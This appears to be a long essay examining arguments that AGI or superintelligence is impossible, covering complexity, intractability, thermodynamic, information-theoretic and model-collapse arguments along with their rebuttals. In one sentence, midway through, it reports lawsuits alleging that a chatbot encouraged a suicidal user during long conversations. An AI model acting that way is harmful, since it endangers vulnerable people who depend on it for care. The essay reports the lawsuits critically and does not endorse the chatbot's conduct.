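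Landgrebe and Smith are right that nothing guarantees the future will resemble the past, but a model trained on the past need not fail. People learn under the same uncertainty, and they manage. The coin game is also non-ergodic, yet two lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith answer that so simple an example doesn't generalize to real complex systems. That may be true, but then non-ergodicity alone can't be what makes a system impossible to model.

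Their account of people causes a further difficulty. They write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic events "without any preparation", and they call this intelligence. Simon asks what such coping amounts to. People deal with hurricanes by using rough approximations, the best of which are computer models. If using rough approximations counts as coping, a machine can cope too. Otherwise people don't cope either, and the human standard is lower than the argument assumes.

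### Matching a brain without copying it

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) challenges the premise that engineers must emulate the brain. Rapaport is a computer scientist at Buffalo, where Smith also teaches. He distinguishes simulating a behavior, which means getting the same results by any method, from emulating it, which means getting them in the same way, perhaps down to the individual steps. He says most AI researchers only want simulation. Human beings differ widely in intelligence, and an AGI only has to come within their range.

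Simon makes a similar distinction with hurricanes. No model can predict to the minute when a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Someone who hopes to live forever as a computer file may need an exact copy of one brain, but a machine that can do research only has to be a new example of an intelligent system, and it doesn't have to be complex in the way a brain is. Even if complexity were necessary, Simon doubts that computers lack it, because the settings of a neural network shift throughout its training, and the process can be chaotic and non-ergodic.

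Landgrebe and Smith reply that intelligence requires the whole system to work, since drugs or illness that disturb one part of a brain impair thought. This shows how much a brain depends on its parts, but not that every intelligent thing needs the same parts. A petrol car stops when its fuel pump fails, but an electric car runs without one. Rapaport adds that engineers often build things they can't fully analyse. Landgrebe and Smith count steam engines as complex systems, and people built those long before they had a good theory of them.

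Rapaport also objects to the standard the book sets for success. For self-driving cars, for instance, Landgrebe and Smith ask for a reliability that only a mathematical proof could provide and that no human driver offers. He thinks imperfect models may even be an advantage, because a mind that tried to take account of everything would never act. His objection seems right for AGI as most people use the term. It is weaker for work where a rare mistake is catastrophic, but even there the fair comparison is with the people who now do the job.

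### Whether the impossibility is mathematical

The book distinguishes three kinds of impossibility. Something is technically impossible if present technology can't do it, physically impossible if it would break a law of nature, and mathematically impossible if mathematics alone rules it out, whatever data, hardware or brains anyone has. The book's example of the third kind is the halting problem, which is to write one program that can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved by contradiction that this can't be done. If such a program existed, someone could use it to build another that stops exactly when the first predicts it won't. Landgrebe and Smith say they mainly mean mathematical impossibility when they call AGI impossible.

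Rapaport points out that the book never gives a proof of this sort. He separates an "epistemic cannot" (nobody knows a method for modelling complex systems) from a "logical cannot" (there can't be such a method). The book's claim requires a logical cannot, but the book offers evidence only for an epistemic one, repeatedly saying that no "known" or "existing" mathematics will do. Its survey of known methods is also incomplete. It counts only three types of logic that a computer can carry out, and Rapaport easily names three more.

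The book tries to rule out future methods by arguing that they would require a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. In the University at Buffalo announcement of the book, Smith said of such an advance, "We are not holding our breath." His doubt is reasonable, but earlier people could not have imagined calculus, and eminent physicists can be wrong about the future of mathematics. Rapaport also notes that the book's main textbook source on complex systems calls these systems "algorithmic" and says that science can understand them.

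The gap is easier to see in the 2026 paper, where Landgrebe and Smith take up two theoretical objections. One appeals to a theorem that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. They answer, correctly, that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function to approximate. The other is Deutsch's argument from the universality of computation. They call that universality a conjecture, and add that simulating a brain would require the equation that governs it and the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody could ever measure. They also say that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of events.

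A person lives through only one course of events, so a working simulation of one clever person would already meet their own definition of an AGI. They also seem not to notice how much the rest of the reply concedes. They now say they don't claim that a brain's dynamics would be "uncomputable once known", and they describe the obstacle as the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. But the book had defined mathematical impossibility as something that does not depend on missing data, and unmeasured particles are a case of missing data.

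This is why the parallel with perpetual motion fails. A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without examining it because the second law of thermodynamics, tested for more than 150 years, covers every design. Landgrebe and Smith reject AGI because we don't know, and in their view can't find out, how the brain works in enough detail. That ignorance may last, but it isn't a law of nature. Nor does prediction always require such detail, since an engineer can use thermodynamics to predict the pressure in a boiler without knowing where any molecule is. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a gas at rest is ergodic and a brain isn't. They would still have to show that nobody will find a useful shortcut for modeling brains, and so far they have shown only that the known shortcuts are poor.

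Their case looks more like the Paris academicians' resolution of 1775, which rested on a record of failure rather than a general law.

### The book's own test

The record has changed most on language. The book calls mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, so by its own standard a machine that mastered conversation would be an AGI. In passages that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a network whose replies would suit any given conversation as a whole. They expected conversation programs to answer an urgent call for help with a routine question, and to keep failing to understand puns.

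Companies have since trained models on trillions of words. In 2026 a chatbot can usually explain a pun, and it will usually tell someone with chest pains to call an ambulance. It can also keep track of a conversation that runs to many pages. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to play a human character. The judges picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time.

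Five minutes is short, and chatbots still fail in important ways. Several families have sued, alleging that a chatbot encouraged a suicidal user during long conversations. In 2024, Rapaport thought that language models only appeared to understand, and that they lacked a real ability to remember, reason or revise their beliefs. So nobody has shown that a machine has mastered language in the book's full sense. But the specific failures that Landgrebe and Smith predicted are no longer typical, and there turned out to be enough data to produce fluent, relevant conversation.

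They now concede that language models are useful partial models, and that programmers who check the output carefully can use them very efficiently. They direct their criticism at benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report scores. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and finding material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. OpenAI also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions, which suggests that the models had been trained on them.

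Memorized answers raise a model's score, while faulty tests lower it by rejecting correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to limit memorization. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it at its release, against more than 70 per cent for comparable models on the older test. They acknowledge that part of the drop came from harder problems. Still, fixing nearly a quarter of those problems is much more than one would expect from a system that could only repeat its training data.

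To their credit, they say that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis. They make a new prediction, that machines will be unable to handle sequences of words absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any paragraph a user types is a new sequence, and models answer it. Perhaps they mean new kinds of problem. That would be a fair test if someone specified in advance which problems count as new. Otherwise, any success could be explained as something the model had seen before.

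### The intractability theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) have tried to supply the kind of proof that Landgrebe and Smith's book lacks. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a program for it exists in principle. But they claim to prove that finding that program by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow astronomically as situations become more complicated.

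The theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia. She can draw error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her task is to find a program, below some maximum length, that gives human-like responses slightly more often than chance. If a person might give 10 of the 1,000 possible responses to a situation, chance is 1 per cent, and her program has to beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as the situations get larger. She doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

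The proof links her task to a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The puzzle supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise: either some short program predicts every label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One has to decide which. Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on the labelled strings several times and test the resulting programs on fresh ones. If the best program beat chance, the perfect predictor would exist, and if not, it wouldn't. She would have solved the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method can exist. (Like most results of this kind, it assumes that a large family of notoriously hard problems has no fast solution, which nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.)

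*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) finds the fault in the step that applies the learning method to the puzzle. The method was supposed to learn from human behavior, but the puzzle's strings can come from any source that a fast program could sample, and nobody has shown that they resemble anything people do. A method might learn human behavior well and fail completely on the strings, without producing the contradiction the proof needs. The proof does work if the method has to learn from every such source, but then it shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

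Guerzhoy illustrates the point with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "human behavior" with "the correct labels for ImageNet" leaves every step of the proof unchanged, but the conclusion is then that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs, which machines learned to do in 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that a machine can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

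Human behavior, like photographs, has a lot of structure. Chess players mostly make legal moves, and people writing in English mostly produce grammatical sentences. A learning method can have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others, that suits this structure. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had one that suited images. A 2024 notice on the website Neerlandistiek for one of van Rooij's talks states the theorem more cautiously than the paper does, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

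Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical description of human behavior and a proof that this behavior is hard to learn, and nobody has either. One might argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, which scrambles text so thoroughly that no method could learn to predict the result. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they use pencil and paper, their written steps may give the learner enough information to predict the result. Failing to guess a message encrypted with a secret key is also hardly a failure of intelligence.

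Van Rooij and colleagues also infer that today's AI systems fail even the theorem's low standard, and that their likeness to people disappears under rigorous testing. Some of the likeness does disappear. But language models constantly produce replies that a person might give, which a program picking letters at random would almost never do. These examples are compatible with the theorem, which is about what happens as situations grow without limit, but they contradict the inference that today's systems fail its standard.

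Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like intelligence is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Even if the theorem were repaired, it would cover only machines that learn to act as people do. AlphaZero learned chess without human games and often plays moves that a grandmaster would not consider. People who hope AI will cure diseases want correct answers, whether or not a person would have given them.

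## What energy limits rule out

Landgrebe and Smith, and van Rooij and colleagues, looked to mathematics for a law against AGI. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning professor at Cambridge, looks instead to the second law of thermodynamics. He published *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* in November 2025, the week news broke that Yann LeCun was leaving the AI laboratory he had founded at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar investment in superintelligence reminded Lawrence of his imaginary carmakers of 1925 and their fuelless car.

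In the main text of the post, Lawrence calls the promise of superintelligence "just as silly as the promise of perpetual motion", but the footnote narrows the target to the singularity. Lawrence has no doubt that AI will change the world as much as the car did. A machine that did research ten times better than any person would be superhuman, but it would still need energy, just as a very fast car still needs fuel.

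Lawrence wavers similarly in his talks. *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, from March 2026, lists four physical limits that superintelligence would violate. The October talk, *Information and Intelligence* (Lawrence, 2026), drops the list and leaves the comparison with perpetual motion as a question, "Same fundamental impossibility?"

### From Maxwell's demon to the cost of erasing a bit

Lawrence starts from a thought experiment in which cleverness seems to produce perpetual motion. In the nineteenth century, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny demon guarding a door between two halves of a box of gas. The demon lets fast molecules through to the right and slow ones to the left. The right side heats up and the left side cools down, although the demon does no work on the gas. An engine could then run on the temperature difference, which would make the box a perpetual motion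 machine of the second kind.

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule in a chamber, with surroundings at temperature *T*. His engine works in four steps:

1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the chamber, which traps the molecule in one half.
2. It finds out which half the molecule is in.
3. It attaches a weight to the partition, so that the molecule pushes the partition into the empty half and lifts the weight.
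4. It takes the partition out, and the chamber is as it was at the start.

A gas of one molecule in a volume *V* exerts a pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. As its volume doubles, the gas does *kT* ln 2 of work. Heat from the surroundings replaces the energy the molecule loses, so the engine has turned heat entirely into work, and the demon can repeat the process.

If the second law holds, entropy must rise somewhere to offset this. Szilard thought the rise came in the second step, because finding out where the molecule is must create entropy. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, and his colleague Charles Bennett placed it later. After the fourth step, the demon's memory still holds a record of "left" or "right". The demon has to clear that record to use the memory again, and clearing it turns two possible states into one. This lowers the entropy of the memory by *k* ln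 2, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much.

Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. This loss exactly cancels the demon's gain. Bub (2002), in *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation*, defends this explanation against critics and argues that acquiring information need not increase entropy, but destroying it must.

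The principle gives Lawrence his link between intelligence and energy. If even an ideal demon can't make decisions for free, no thinking machine can.

### Norton's objection

John Norton, a philosopher of physics at Pittsburgh, thinks the link rests on a coincidence. Physicists calculate the entropy of a gas by adding up −*p* log *p* over its possible states, where *p* is the probability of each, and multiplying by *k*. Information theorists use the same formula without the *k*. But Norton argues in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken* (2026) that the probabilities mean different things. A gas molecule with a probability of one half of being on the left moves around and spends half its time there. A molecule that stores a bit has to stay in place for the memory to work, so the probability only describes our ignorance of where the molecule is.

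In his more technical paper, *Too Good to Be True* (2026), Norton finds that the procedures proposed for erasing ordinary symmetrical memories always create *k* ln 2 of entropy, or about 0.69*k*, whatever the odds that the bit is 0 or 1. If this entropy came from the information, erasing a lopsided bit should create less of it. For a bit that is a 1 nine times out of ten, the information formula gives about 0.33*k*, and it gives the full *k* ln 2 only when 0 and 1 are equally likely. Each procedure includes a step that lets the memory wander freely between its two states, and Norton thinks this wandering creates the entropy.

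He also says we can show that the demon fails without using information theory. Before Szilard, the physicist Marian Smoluchowski described a demon that is only a trapdoor on a weak spring, which fast molecules can push open from one side. It doesn't gather or erase information, but it fails too, because a door light enough for a molecule to open has thermal energy of its own and flaps at random.

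Norton holds that overcoming such fluctuations is the main source of entropy in any process on this scale. Making a step 20 times more likely to finish than to slip back requires creating entropy of *k* ln 20, or about 3*k*. That is more than four times the entropy required by Landauer's principle, and Szilard's engine has several steps.

Most physicists seem to side with Landauer. *Going Round in Circles* (2014), an article on the dispute, describes an apparent consensus that information processing and thermodynamics are connected. In 2012 physicists in Lyon stored a bit in the position of a tiny glass bead held by lasers. As they erased the bit more slowly, the heat released fell towards *kT* ln 2. This confirms the number for that procedure but doesn't refute Norton, who expects such a procedure to release at least that much heat.

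If Norton is right, Lawrence's argument no longer connects thermodynamics to intelligence. Thinking machines would still need energy, because Norton's energy requirements are higher than Landauer's.

### The four limits in the March talk

The first item on Lawrence's list is the speed of learning. He relies on the Cramér-Rao bound, a theorem in statistics that limits how precisely anyone can estimate something from a given amount of data. If a coin may be slightly biased, an unbiased estimate of its chance of landing heads will typically be off by about 5 percentage points after 100 tosses and about half a point after 10,000. Nobody, however intelligent, can do better from the tosses alone.

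The bound is real, and it is a good argument against the idea that a machine could deduce all of biology from a few observations. But it also applies to people, so it can't show that machines will never learn faster than people do. A machine could collect more data than a person, or waste less of it. Whether it could make useful data by computation alone is a separate question. Lawrence himself says the limit means a system "can't learn infinitely fast", which is an argument only against unlimited AI.

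His second limit is finite memory. Neither machines nor people can store an infinite amount, and an ordinary laptop can already store more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

The third limit is Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Lawrence cites estimates that the brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second. A machine that erased 10^15 bits a second for a year would need at least about 90 joules, roughly enough to lift 9 kilograms by one metre. *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) puts the brain's power use at about 20 watts. Over a year that is about 6 × 10^8 joules, around seven million times the machine's minimum. At 10^18 erasures a second, the minimum rises to 90,000 joules a year, still only about one part in 7,000 of what a brain uses.

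Norton's higher energy requirements change little. If each operation is one step and has to be 20 times more likely to finish than to slip back, the year's work takes about 400 joules. At odds of 10^15 to one, it takes about 4,500. Real operations take many steps, and Lawrence adds that a machine also needs to gather and move data, but these figures are far below the brain's 600 million joules. Physics therefore allows a machine that performs as many operations as a brain with much less energy. In an earlier talk, *Information Engines*, Lawrence said that the energy value of information matters most at microscopic scales.

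The last item on the list is unavoidable entropy production, which means no machine is perfectly efficient. A coal-fired power station wastes more than half of its heat and still supplies a city with electricity. Waste makes a machine more expensive to run, but it doesn't limit how intelligent the machine can be.

All four limits also apply to human brains, so they cannot rule out human-level intelligence, and none of them sets in just above that level. They do rule out a machine that learns instantly, remembers everything and uses no energy. Lawrence seems to mean such a machine when he attributes the hype partly to confusing capability with "unbounded intelligence".

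He also calls recursive self-improvement a fallacy, because every round of it needs learning, memory, computation and erasure. Ordinary science needs these too, and it has improved its own instruments for four centuries. The limits show that self-improvement must use energy and must have a ceiling, but not that the ceiling is low or that one round of improvement can't yield the resources for the next.

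### What the inaccessible game proves

Lawrence is trying to build a theory that would better support the comparison. *The Inaccessible Game* (Lawrence, 2025) describes a "game" without players, a collection of random quantities that nobody outside can observe. Three of its four axioms come from earlier work by John Baez, Tobias Fritz and Tom Leinster. Roughly, they require that information losses add up when one process follows another, average when a coin toss decides between two processes, and change only slightly when a process changes slightly. Baez and his colleagues proved that any measure of information loss that meets these conditions must be a difference in entropy, up to a constant factor.

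The fourth axiom, which is Lawrence's own, is that the entropies of the separate quantities always add up to the same total. For example, suppose two fair coins always land the same way up. Each coin alone has one bit of entropy, which makes two, but the pair has only one bit, because if you see one coin, you know how the other landed. The second bit is correlation. If the coins gradually become independent, the entropy of the pair rises to two bits and the correlation falls to zero, while the coins' separate entropies still add up to two. In symbols, *I* + *H* = *C*, where *I* is the correlation, *H* is the entropy of the whole system and *C* is constant.

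Lawrence then assumes that *H* rises as fast as this constraint allows and derives the system's motion. Near any point, the motion splits into one part that resembles friction and another that resembles the swing of a frictionless pendulum. Physicists already use equations of this kind to describe many real systems. When there are very many quantities and their correlations meet certain conditions, keeping the total entropy fixed amounts to conserving energy, and Landauer's principle follows. He checks parts of the theory on three two-valued variables, a standard model of a magnet, and a weight on a spring.

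These results concern entropy and depend on the fourth axiom and the rule that *H* rises as fast as it can, both of which Lawrence postulates. He also restricts the game to one convenient family of probability distributions and admits that he hasn't shown this to be necessary. The game should begin with the whole system certain and its parts uncertain, but the ordinary entropy used in the first version doesn't allow this. In *The Origin of the Inaccessible Game*, Lawrence (2026) avoids the problem by using the entropy of quantum mechanics, which does allow it for entangled particles.

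The papers don't prove a theorem about intelligence. They don't define how capable a system is, so they can't set a maximum. Deriving Landauer's principle suggests the theory may be on the right track, but physicists already had the principle, and it leaves plenty of room for superhuman machines. The game is also sealed off from its surroundings, whereas an AI system takes in electricity, data and corrections from people. Someone would have to show that a limit on the game also applies to AI.

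In the post, Lawrence called the work "clearly still a long way from its destination" and said he was pretty sure it contained mistakes. In the October talk, he invited criticism of the fourth axiom and said that if it is flawed, everything else he has done collapses. He was confident that superintelligence is like perpetual motion before he had the theory, and the theory doesn't yet justify that confidence.

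### How much computing physics allows

Other physicists have calculated upper limits for computers. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculates them for a laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Under quantum mechanics, a system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Lloyd counts all the energy in the laptop's mass, *E* = *mc*^2, or about 9 × 10^16 joules. This gives a maximum of about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, on a memory of about 10^31 bits.

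Nobody will ever build such a laptop, because using all of its mass as energy would make it hotter than the centre of the sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the limit by a factor of 1,000 for operations done in parallel and a factor of a billion for operations done one after another. It also considers a less exotic computer that stores its bits in atomic nuclei, with a limit of around 10^39 operations a second. That is still 10^21 times the highest brain estimate that Lawrence cites.

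Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the whole universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the beginning of time, on about 10^90 bits, leaving out gravity. Singular growth is therefore impossible for anything that needs physical operations, because the curve 1/(1 − *t*) from the strict definition of the singularity passes 10^120, and every other finite number, before the year is over.

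Steady exponential growth has to stop as well. Anders Sandberg explains why in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. Suppose a civilization spreads out at the speed of light and turns everything it reaches into memory. The mass within its reach grows with the cube of time. The most information each kilogram can hold grows with the radius, so the limit on total information grows with the fourth power of time. Doubling the time multiplies that limit by 16, but exponential growth eventually exceeds it.

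Energy would run short long before then. Sandberg calculates that if electricity use kept doubling about every 19 years, in about 300 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and in about 900 the sun's entire output. He concludes that a singularity can't require infinite energy, but that we still know little about how much it would require, because nobody knows whether superintelligence depends on a few clever ideas or on enormous computations.

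### Whether a brain-scale machine needs too much power

A more practical objection is that machines are so inefficient that an intelligent one would need too much energy to run. The physicist Lawrence Krauss, whom Sandberg quotes, estimated that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of what all of humanity uses. He put the brain's power use at 10 watts, so computers would have to become a trillion times more efficient to match it. That would require about 40 doublings in efficiency, or about 120 years at three years per doubling.

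Sandberg replies that efficiency had been doubling about every 1.6 years, which would cut the wait to little more than 60 years. He also calculates that the 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations a second on the average computer of the time, more than most estimates of what a brain does. He says one can get any answer one wants by choosing the number of operations.

Estimates of the brain's efficiency depend heavily on what counts as an erased bit. If every arithmetic step in a detailed simulation of every synapse (a junction between nerve cells) counts as one, the brain uses less than ten times the minimum energy that physics allows. This estimate corrects Sandberg's figure for Landauer's bound, which is too low. If each firing of a nerve cell counts as one erased bit instead, as in one model, the brain uses tens of billions of times more energy than it needs.

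A machine also doesn't have to work the way a brain does. One model of a nerve cell takes about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond, while a simpler one takes 13 and may be good enough. A person could take an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, but a computer does it almost instantly with very little energy because it doesn't have to use conscious thought.

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, revive the objection for superhuman machines. They argue that a superintelligence would have to outdo a large population, not just one brain, since societies advance through many people working together. If it were also far less efficient than brains, it would probably need orders of magnitude more energy than highly industrialized countries have. But they limit this conclusion to "current computer architectures" and say imitating biology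 or some other new technology might solve the problem. Their argument is therefore a forecast about engineering, unlike the law against perpetual motion.

Today's computers are wasteful. A very large AI data centre can draw 946 megawatts, about as much power as 47 million human brains, but nobody thinks it does the thinking of 47 million people.

But 946 megawatts is also less than a ten-thousandth of Krauss's 10 terawatts, and a data centre of that size can serve a great many users at once. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which would run a brain for about 43 seconds. Many of the answers would take a person longer than that to write. (The figure leaves out the energy that went into training the model.)

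The cost of running a brain-scale machine depends mostly on how much computing a brain does. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 simple operations a second on 700 watts. If that is enough to match a brain, the electricity costs about 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 10^18 operations a second, a middling estimate that Sandberg cites, it costs about $70 an hour, comparable to a professional's wage. At 10^22, a figure he has used to be cautious, it costs $700,000 an hour, which hardly anyone would pay until chips improved.

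## Whether a system can learn without new data

A machine may have all the energy it needs and still lack facts, so showing that it has enough energy does not settle whether a system that learns without new data is like a perpetual motion machine.

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) asked but did not settle whether recursive self-improvement could run in a sealed system or would need contact with the internet, people or other AIs. William Dembski, a mathematician and a leading advocate of intelligent design, writes in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction* that AI "can never bootstrap itself to full human functioning". He also doubts that a creation can be of a higher order of being than its creator.

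### The theorems behind the objection

The simplest support for this view is the data processing inequality. Suppose that *X* is whether a patient has a disease, *Y* is the result of a blood test, and *Z* is a nurse's copy of that result, made without seeing the patient. By the theorem, *Z* carries no more information about *X* than *Y* does. Information theorists measure this information by the mutual information *I*(*X*;*Y*), the number of bits by which knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. If half the patients have the disease and the test is right nine times in ten, the result carries about 0.53 bits. If the nurse miscopies one result in ten, the copy carries about 0.32.

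The proof is short. One can add up what *Y* and *Z* together reveal about *X* in either order:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) + *I*(*X*;*Z*|*Y*) = *I*(*X*;*Z*) + *I*(*X*;*Y*|*Z*)

The term *I*(*X*;*Z*|*Y*) is the information about *X* that the copy adds for someone who already has the test result. It is zero because the nurse used only that result to make the copy. The last term can't be negative, so *I*(*X*;*Z*) can't exceed *I*(*X*;*Y*).

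Now let *X* be the world, *Y* an AI's training data and *Z* whatever the AI writes afterwards. *Z* can't contain more information about the world than *Y* does. The theorem is beyond dispute, but it assumes that nothing from the world reaches *Z* except through *Y*, so it no longer applies if the nurse telephones the patient. Under the theorem, information also counts as available whenever the data determine the answer, even if working the answer out would take a million years.

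The no free lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search problems in 1997, are about methods rather than data. Suppose three closed boxes may each contain a prize, with all eight arrangements equally likely. No strategy for choosing which box to open next finds prizes faster on average than any other, because opening one box gives no information about the others. More generally, the theorems show that in any finite search, all methods that never look in the same place twice do equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

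The average in the no-free-lunch theorem is a poor guide to real problems because it gives equal weight to every possible problem, and nearly all of them have no pattern. The problems people care about usually do, so a learner with a suitable inductive bias will do better on those and worse on problems people don't need to solve. The theorem does show that every learner needs such a bias, but so do people. In 2005 Wolpert and Macready also found an exception for self-play, in which candidates compete to produce a champion. Some self-play methods outperform others even when averaged over all possible problems.

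Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks have proposed a related law, conservation of information, which holds that finding a better way to search takes as much information as the better search supplies. Suppose one of a million boxes contains a prize and you may open only one. A blind guess succeeds with probability *p* = 1/1,000,000. A list of 1,000 boxes that includes the right one raises this to *q* = 1/1,000. Dembski and Marks call log₂(*q*/*p*), here about 10 bits, the "active information" that the list supplies. But a random list of 1,000 boxes includes the prize only once in 1,000 times, so someone who draws a list at random and then picks a box from it still has one chance in a million.

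The arithmetic is right, but it applies only when the number of looks is fixed in advance, and someone who can open all million boxes doesn't need a list. It also treats the search method as if it were picked at random, whereas programmers choose learning methods they expect to work. Dembski and Marks can answer that the programmers have supplied the missing information. If so, people can supply it in a fairly short program, and the law does not limit how well that program can learn to play chess or design a chip.

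### Models trained on their own output

The critics' best-known evidence is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a 2024 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and so on. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Researchers call this degradation model collapse.

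When a model learns only from another model's output, rare features disappear first. Suppose that a phrase occurs in one sentence in 1,000, and that a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, and a successor trained without the phrase is unlikely to produce it. In a simplified case, where each model exactly copies the frequencies in a sample of *N* sentences, the chance that two random sentences differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/*N* in every generation, so a larger sample slows the loss of variety but doesn't stop it.

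Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, tried to use model collapse to prove that the singularity is not near. He argued that a system heading for a singularity must depend less and less on people, so the share of outside data in its training must fall towards zero, which makes collapse inevitable.

A later revision of the paper drops that last step, and simple arithmetic shows why. Let *α* be the share of fresh outside data in a round of training, and suppose each model learns its mixture perfectly. Each round then multiplies the distance between the model and the truth by 1 − *α*. If the share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the distance after *n* rounds is 1/(*n* + 1) of what it was, so the model approaches the truth even though the share of outside data approaches zero. If the share falls faster, from 1/4 to 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the distance remains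 forever. The outcome depends on the total correction over time, the sample size and whether the system keeps its old data. A perfect learner with no outside data would reproduce itself exactly in every generation, so it would neither collapse nor improve.

Models trained on earlier models' output degrade much less when their training data still includes the old data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text, their models degraded only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared two methods, replacing the data in each generation and adding the new output to all earlier data, and concluded that the second avoids collapse rather than delaying it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1 per cent of real data changes the outcome.

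For a broad family of standard statistical models, the size of the difference is known. If each generation's output replaces the last, every round adds roughly the same squared error, so after 100 rounds the error is about 100 times what the real data alone would give. If the data accumulate, the error added in round *n* shrinks as 1/*n*², so the total stays below about 1.64 times what the real data alone would give. That limit is π²/6, the sum of the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, and it gives *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) its title. As *Position* (2025) points out, the share of real data falls towards zero even when the data accumulate, yet the error stays bounded.

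Some researchers don't accept that the problem is solved. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixing in real data doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share vanishes. Part of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. That paper compares a mixture with the same number of purely real examples, 500 in one experiment, and finds that the mixture does worse. In the more hopeful papers, collapse means that errors keep growing from one generation to the next, so both findings can be true. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) adds that accumulating data protects well-behaved models, but some models collapse severely anyway.

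An AI that trains on an archive and its own writing may avoid collapse and keep what it knew, but nothing in these results suggests that it will learn more. In an experiment in the revised version of Zenil's paper, a learner had to work out short hidden programs from some of the 0s and 1s they produced. When it trained on its own predictions, it stayed perfectly consistent with everything it had accepted, but it was right about new cases only 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance, and found the exact program in 2 per cent of cases. When it could obtain independently verified observations chosen at random, its accuracy rose to 99 per cent and it found 87.5 per cent of the programs. When it could choose the observations itself, both figures reached 100 per cent. These were tiny programs, and large language models may behave differently.

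### How AlphaZero got better than its own games

AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero became superhuman by training on their own games, unlike the language models that deteriorated when trained on model-generated text. AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes a Go position and produces suggested moves and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search program explores many continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. The program plays whole games against itself using this search, and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggestions are closer to the moves the search chose and its estimates are closer to the actual results.

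The games are better training data than the network could produce alone, because the search has improved the moves and the final score has corrected the estimates. A language model that trains on its own unfiltered text has neither advantage.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero had started from random play and, after three days and 4.9 million games, won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero later overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours of training, but that training took a lot of computation, on thousands of specialized chips.

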